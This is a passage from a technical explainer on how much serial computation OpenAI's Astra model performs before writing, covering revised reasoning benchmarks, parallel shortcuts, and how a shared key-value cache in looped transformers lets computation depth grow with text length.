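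It later turned out that Astra could get some long problems right without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. For example, dividing a small whole number by a larger one and rounding down gives zero, whatever happened earlier. New versions of the test therefore used only swaps of variables, or only addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison called XOR. These operations can produce any value, so the most obvious guesses no longer work. All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led by about a factor of three.

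Even these versions don't force a model to take one step at a time. It can combine neighboring swaps in pairs and then combine the results, as small transformers learned to do with rearrangements, so a chain of 32 swaps could take five rounds instead of 32. The scores are good evidence that Astra does more serial computation before it writes, but we can't tell from them how many layers it has. The depth of the computation graph is also a poor predictor of this ability, since a difference of at most two in depth came with a difference of seven in the original test.

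### When loops share a cache

Pachocki's figure would be less informative if Astra's loops shared a key-value cache. In most looped transformers, each loop has its own cache and can't use what later loops computed for earlier tokens, so the longest path of serial computation stays within a fixed number of loops, however long the text is.

Separate caches take up a lot of memory, so some designs reuse the space. Suppose that a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on:

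| Place in the cache | First written by | Overwritten by | Used at the next token by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | Loop 1 |
| 2 | Loop 2 | Loop 7 | Loop 2 |
| 3 | Loop 3 | Loop 8 | Loop 3 |
| 4 | Loop 4 | Loop 9 | Loop 4 |
| 5 | Loop 5 | Loop 10 | Loop 5 |

At the next token, loop 1 uses what loop 6 computed for the previous token. The computation can then go through five more loops and pass its result to loop 1 of the following token. Each token adds about five loops to the longest path, so after 1,000 tokens that path could run through about 5,000 loops instead of ten. The intermediate results never have to appear in the text. Sheffield and colleagues class a looped model with a shared cache very differently from one with separate caches, because with a shared cache the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

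Such a model would have recurrence over time, like the Sokoban agent. It could keep a half-finished plan in the cache and continue working on it at the next token, but it is unclear whether training would teach it to do so. Huginn and Ouro can both run with shared caches, but their developers introduced this mainly to save memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so its developers released the version with separate caches.

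OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works. Pachocki's statement does not specify whether the depth is for one token or for the longest path through a whole text. If he meant one token, a shared cache could still make the path through the whole text many times longer. His statement rules out that growth only if he meant the whole text.

Pachocki made the statement in September, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. Sheffield and colleagues had no depths to report for other companies' closed models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They suggest that companies could publish a model's depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth, which would allow comparisons without revealing the design.
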